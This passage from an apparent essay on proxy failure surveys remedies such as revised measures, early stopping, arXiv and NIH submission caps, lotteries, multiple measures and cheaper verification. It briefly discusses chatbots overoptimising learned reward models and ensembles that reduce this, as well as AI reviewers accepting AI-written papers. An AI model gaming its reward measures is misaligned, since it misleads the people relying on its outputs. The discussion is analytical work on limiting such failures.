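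Neth objects that the scheme requires the same measurements whose absence led people to use a proxy. To find the sensitivities, the designer has to measure every feature that might enter the proxy and know how much each contributes to the goal. Anyone who could do that might as well pursue the goal directly. The objection is decisive for things that nobody can measure, but weaker for things that are only expensive to measure. A ministry that can't afford to inspect music teaching in 20,000 schools every year might be able to inspect 50 schools every three years, which could be enough to show that music had become the scarce feature. Neth accepts that changing a proxy over time can sometimes prevent proxy failure.

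A second difficulty is that people respond to the new measure as they did to the old one. John and colleagues call this the proxy treadmill, a term from the biologists Dakota McCoy and David Haig. In early pregnancy, a mother's body once used a hormone as a sign that the embryo was viable. Embryos evolved a mimic of the hormone, mothers came to require more of it, and embryos now produce enormous amounts. Similarly, as school grades rose and became less informative, university admissions officers began to consider extracurricular activities, which applicants then accumulated. Insurers' downcoding has likewise given doctors a reason to buy better scribes.

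John and colleagues expect the treadmill to make measures unstable, inflated and ever more elaborate, but they note that some measures are hard to inflate because the goal itself produces them, and that some costly signals stay informative even as they grow. A revision that keeps a measure useful for five years may well be worth making, although AI will probably shorten that period.

Frequent revision also harms people who were not gaming the measure. A school that spent three years building a good course around the old syllabus loses part of that work, along with whatever its teachers had learned about teaching those topics efficiently. The ministry can no longer compare this year's results with those of ten years ago.

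### Stopping before the goal falls

Programmers who train software usually set some examples aside and never train on them. They stop training when the software's performance on those examples starts to get worse, even if performance on the training examples is still improving. This is called early stopping. An institution can do something similar if it has a measure that nobody is trying to raise.

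Teachers in American schools have little reason to prepare pupils for the National Assessment of Educational Progress, because only a sample of pupils take it, each answers only some of the questions, and the government publishes no results for individual pupils or schools. Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron (1998) used it to check gains on Kentucky's own test, which brought schools rewards or penalties. In mathematics, gains in the early 1990s were about four times as large on the state test as on the national one. In fourth-grade reading, scores rose a lot on the state test and not at all on the national one. The comparison gave Kentucky good reason to discount its scores, but it was not evidence that pupils were learning less than before.

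Neth advises institutions to stop optimising when the goal starts to fall, an approach he calls chill optimisation. It requires much less knowledge than Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's scheme, because the institution only has to know whether the goal is going up or down. Its guarantee is also weaker, because if the goal falls from the first day, the institution will do some damage before it stops.

The independent measure has to be precise enough to show a decline and quick enough to show it in time. Interval cancers are a good candidate in breast screening, because finding harmless tumours doesn't change their number. But at the rate in MASAI's control group, a programme that screens 50,000 women a year would have only about 88 of them. Chance alone could move that number by 18 in either direction, so a 20% increase might pass unnoticed for a year, and the cancers can take two years to appear.

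Faster optimisation makes it harder to catch damage by checking the goal at intervals. In Neth's example, an optimiser that starts with 2 units of each feature does all its damage while adding the last quarter unit of happiness. A manager who checked the goal after every half unit would see steady improvement until the final check, after the damage had occurred.

Even with a good independent measure, institutions find it hard to stop optimising a proxy. When the independent measure starts to fall, the proxy is usually still rising, as managers have often promised their superiors it would. Neth mentions legal and institutional reasons to continue. People may also disagree about why the independent measure fell. If literacy drops two years after schools adopt a tutoring program, the supplier can blame a pandemic or a change in the school population, and may be right.

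Competition is another obstacle. John and colleagues recount that Princeton University tried on its own to halt grade inflation, but no other university followed, students began to rank Princeton lower, and it eventually abandoned the policy. A rule for stopping would have had to apply to Princeton's rivals too.

The independent measure can also lose its independence. If ministries cancelled tutoring contracts when national assessment scores fell, suppliers would start preparing pupils for the assessment. Its organisers would then have to keep changing the questions and the schools they sample.

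An institution that stops early also misses any later improvement. Results often dip while people learn to use a new tool, and a strict stopping rule would end the experiment during the dip. A fixed limit has the same problem. In Raychev and colleagues' experiment, the largest story-writing model peaked long before the smallest ones, so stopping them all at that point would have lost much of the smallest models' later gains.

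### Limiting how much anyone can submit

When the cost of writing a proposal halved, the ten laboratories in Tullock's contest wrote twice as many and saved nothing. If the funder had capped each laboratory at the 9 proposals it used to write, together they would have spent 450,000 instead of 900,000, reviewers would have had no extra work, and each laboratory would still have had one chance in ten. But the laboratories might have spent the saved time strengthening those 9 proposals, as Australian applicants seem to have done when their funder halved the application form.

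On 1 October 2026 arXiv introduced a cap on submissions, which limits each person to two papers per calendar month and three under consideration at a time. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explains that there used to be a practical limit to how fast anyone could write papers, and volunteer moderators restrained the few people who far exceeded it. In September 2026 arXiv received 40,363 submissions, about twice as many as two years earlier, and these generated almost 9,000 support requests. Boboris describes the cap as a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and works out good practice.

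Submissions then rose to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). They had been growing by about 3% a month for two years, and at that rate October's total would have been roughly 41,500 without a cap. So the cap had no visible effect on volume in its first month, though one month is weak evidence. Most scientists never came near the limit of two papers a month. The limit also covers only the person who submits a paper, so the cosmologist who blogs as telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to avoid it by taking turns to submit.

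The total is also a poor proxy for what arXiv wanted. Gault (2026) quotes Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, as saying that a fairly small proportion of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate share of moderators' time. Good papers can wait days or weeks as a result. A cap could shorten those waits even if the total kept rising. Figures on waiting times and rejections would show whether it had.

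The NIH acted a year earlier for a similar reason. Almeida (2026), in *NIH Just Capped Grant Applications at Six Per Year*, reports that one researcher submitted more than 40 applications in a single round. Since 25 September 2025, the NIH has accepted at most six applications a year from each lead researcher. According to Ohio State University's *Annual limit on applications and AI use in grant proposals*, the limit covers resubmissions and renewals as well as new applications, with exceptions for some training and conference grants. There is no good evidence yet of its effect on the number or quality of applications. Comparing years will also be awkward because the first counting period ran for less than eight months (UCSF, *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications*).

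A cap of six applications a year per researcher protects reviewers from a few extreme cases, but not from a modest increase by everyone else. Suppose 990 researchers send 2 applications a year each and another 10 send 20 each, for a total of 2,180. The cap reduces the total to 2,040, or by about 6%. If AI then leads the 990 to send 4 each, the total nearly doubles to 4,020 without anyone exceeding the cap.

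arXiv has already been through several rounds of rule-making. Gault lists a decision in late 2025 to stop accepting review articles and position papers in computer science, a requirement in January 2026 that new authors get an endorsement from an established one, and one-year bans from May for people who submit careless AI-written work. The cap followed in October.

The main objection to caps is that they hold back good work along with bad. Avasthi (2026), in a post she drafted with an AI model's help, complains that arXiv has limited the flow of science to what its volunteers have time to handle. A scientist with automated equipment and AI agents can now get from a question to a result in days, and she sees no reason to call that work less human. Rejected papers also count towards the limit. At two a month, one person would need thirty years to submit OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts,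 even though a computer can check the proofs in nearly half of them.

Avasthi's argument is stronger against a permanent cap than against a temporary one. arXiv could recover some of what is lost under the cap by exempting papers that need little of a moderator's time, such as those with computer-checked proofs. Under a cap, scientists who write in a second language can still use AI's help on every paper they submit. The NIH's accompanying rule against applications substantially developed by AI puts some of that help at risk.

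### Scarce signals of interest

An institution can give each applicant a few tokens to attach to some of their applications, without limiting how many applications they send. AI can write a convincing letter to every employer, but it can't increase the number of tokens an applicant is allowed.

Many American medical graduates apply to dozens of hospital programmes for residency, the years of training in a specialty. In the 2020–21 season, otolaryngology (ear, nose and throat surgery) let each applicant signal particular interest in five programmes. Steven Pletcher and colleagues (2022) found that applicants got interviews from 58% of the programmes they signalled, compared with 23% for the programme each would have signalled next. The rate across all unsignalled programmes was 14%, but using that figure for comparison exaggerates the effect of signalling, because people signal programmes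 that suit them.

An experiment on a Korean dating site supports the idea that the scarcity itself matters. Soohyung Lee and Muriel Niederle gave participants virtual roses to attach to a few of their proposals, and randomly gave some people more roses than others. A rose made the recipient about a fifth more likely to accept.

When residency applicants could signal interest in only five programmes, they had little reason to apply to fewer. Orthopaedic surgery later allowed 30 signals, and applicants then sent fewer applications because programmes seldom interviewed anyone who had not signalled them. With that many signals, the system works much like a cap on applications. The evidence on whether programmes ended up with better-suited doctors is much more limited than the evidence on interviews.

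An employer who receives only signals learns who wants the job but still has to find out who can do it, whereas the cover letters on Freelancer.com also revealed something about ability. Applicants also have to guess where they stand a chance, and a bad guess can waste most of their signals. AI had made it much easier to search widely, and the people who lose most are those for whom that was valuable, such as foreign graduates who know little about individual hospitals, or couples who need two jobs in one city.

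### Drawing lots

Reviewers can struggle to choose between proposals that all read well. Kamerlin (2026), in *Hypercompetition, score compression and AI co-authorship*, used Google's Gemini to write a standard section of an application for a European research fellowship from a two-sentence description of an imaginary applicant. Reviewers give such sections high scores for specific information, which a chatbot can supply. When most applications score close to the maximum, a fraction of a point may decide who gets the money.

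In a partial lottery, reviewers reject the weak proposals, sometimes fund the few outstanding ones outright, and draw lots among the rest. How much is lost by drawing lots depends on how well reviewers can rank the middle group. Elizabeth Pier and colleagues (2018) had 43 reviewers assess 25 NIH applications, all of which had eventually won funding, and found essentially no agreement between reviewers of the same application. But Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015) examined more than 130,000 NIH grants and found that a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations. Reviewers' scores seem to help predict a project's later influence, but perhaps not well enough to separate close competitors.

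Lotteries should also save applicants' effort. If the funder in Tullock's contest awards its grant by lot half the time, with an equal chance for each laboratory, extra proposals are worth half as much and total spending falls from 900,000 to 450,000. This saving depends on the equal chance. If every proposal counts as a ticket, a laboratory's chance is its share of all the proposals, as in Tullock's original contest, and the lottery doesn't reduce spending. Funders who draw lots therefore also need to cap the number of proposals per laboratory, especially once writing one with AI takes almost no effort.

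The Health Research Council of New Zealand was the first major public funder to use a lottery, for small grants to test unconventional ideas. Mengyao Liu and colleagues (2020) surveyed its applicants and got 126 replies. Most said the lottery had not changed how long they spent on their applications. This counts against the prediction that lotteries save applicants time, although people may not remember their hours well and these applications were already short. Of the respondents, 63% found a lottery acceptable for these grants, but only 40% did for other kinds. The British Academy began drawing lots among good applications for its small grants in 2022 and reported a more diverse group of winners.

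Neither trial shows whether the funded research got better or worse. But a lottery makes that easier to study, because winners and losers differ only by chance, so a funder can follow both groups and measure what its money achieved.

A lottery makes no use of what reviewers, or software that assists them, could have learned about the middle group. It also weakens applicants' incentive to improve their proposals, and improving a proposal sometimes improves the project itself. If AI helped applicants find flaws in their experiments before applying, a funder would want to reward them for using it.

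### Using several measures

If the ministry measures music as well as arithmetic, a school will find it harder to raise its arithmetic score by cutting music. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example of a content platform with four values, a platform that starts with a total of 16 ends at 14.1 if it pursues two of them and at 17.3 if it pursues three. Each of the three ends at about 5.8, but the fourth still falls to zero. If the fourth is community well-being, the total may be a poor guide to how users feel about the result.

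Several measures of the same thing help in a different way, by averaging out errors. If every measure has an error variance of 1 and the errors have a correlation of *r*, the average of *k* measures has an error variance of

*r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*

Averaging ten measures with independent errors reduces the error variance to 0.1 times that of a single measure. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to 0.55 times, and adding more measures cannot bring it below 0.5.

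Thomas Coste and colleagues (2023) trained several reward models to score a chatbot's answers. They either used the lowest score each answer received or reduced the score when the models disagreed. When the chatbot picked the highest-scoring of many answers, both methods almost eliminated the decline in true reward. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) also found that combining reward models reduced the problem, but some errors remained because all the models in a group tended to make them.

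If an institution adds its measures together, schools can make up for poor music results with high arithmetic scores. Setting a minimum for each measure prevents this but also blocks some worthwhile trade-offs. For example, a rule that nothing may decline would reject a tutoring program that greatly improved arithmetic but slightly worsened handwriting. Collecting the data also takes schools time, and AI may reduce that burden while making each new measure easier to game. Neth adds that even a large set of proxies can miss something important if nobody can measure it.

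### Making checking cheaper

The remedies so far mostly restrict what people can do with cheap production, and the alternative is to check more of what they produce. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues that checking is becoming the scarce activity. Computing power keeps reducing the cost of automating a task, but the cost of verifying the result depends on human time and on how long the consequences take to appear. People first used AI for chat, pictures and short pieces of code, which they can check in seconds. For longer and riskier tasks, a company may profit from using unchecked output, because it keeps the savings while other people bear much of the risk.

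This is an economic model, not a test of what companies do, but several facts fit it. Programmers with AI agents wrote far more code than they could review and release, and arXiv is short of moderators. However, the effort needed for checking can fall. Proof checkers have made it very small for a large class of mathematical results.

AI can verify claims when there is a standard outside the AI system to check them against. It can run a paper's code on the paper's data to see whether the results match the published numbers, or compare a doctor's billing codes with the recording of the visit. It is much less reliable when it can judge only whether a text seems plausible. *Peer review in the age of machines* (Kukula, 2026) cites evidence that language models acting as reviewers recommended accepting 82% of manuscripts written entirely by AI.

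*Some Simple Economics of AGI* warns about AI systems that share blind spots. Suppose software drafts 1,000 papers and 100 contain a serious error. A checker that catches 90% of the errors passes 910 papers, of which 10 are wrong. If the checker learned from much the same data as the drafting software and catches only 20%, it passes 980, of which 80 are wrong. Readers could be worse off than with no checker if they trust the second batch as much as the first.

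People can deter careless work without checking all of it. Suppose an author uses all 24 submissions that arXiv allows in a year and values each equally. If moderators catch a careless paper with probability *p* and ban its author for a year, submitting it is worthwhile only when 1 − *p* exceeds 24*p*, that is, when *p* is below 4%. An author who submits two papers a year has only two to lose, so moderators would have to catch a third of that author's careless papers. A ban therefore deters mainly prolific authors, who are also the ones arXiv most wants to restrain. The calculation assumes that banned authors can't return through a co-author's account and that moderators rarely accuse honest authors.

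Checking also slows useful work. If a hospital waited for independent coders to approve every AI-drafted note, doctors would lose some of the relief that scribes give them. Widespread checking may also draw people towards work that is easy to check. Mathematicians, for example, might favour problems with short formal statements, and a checked proof is still only a proxy for understanding.

The supply of people who can check the software's work can also shrink. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* points out that people learn to judge work by doing a lot of routine work themselves, and that companies automate routine work first. A hospital could have its trainees read some scans without software, and a law firm could have junior lawyers draft some contracts by hand. Both would save less now in order to have people in ten years who can tell when the software is wrong.
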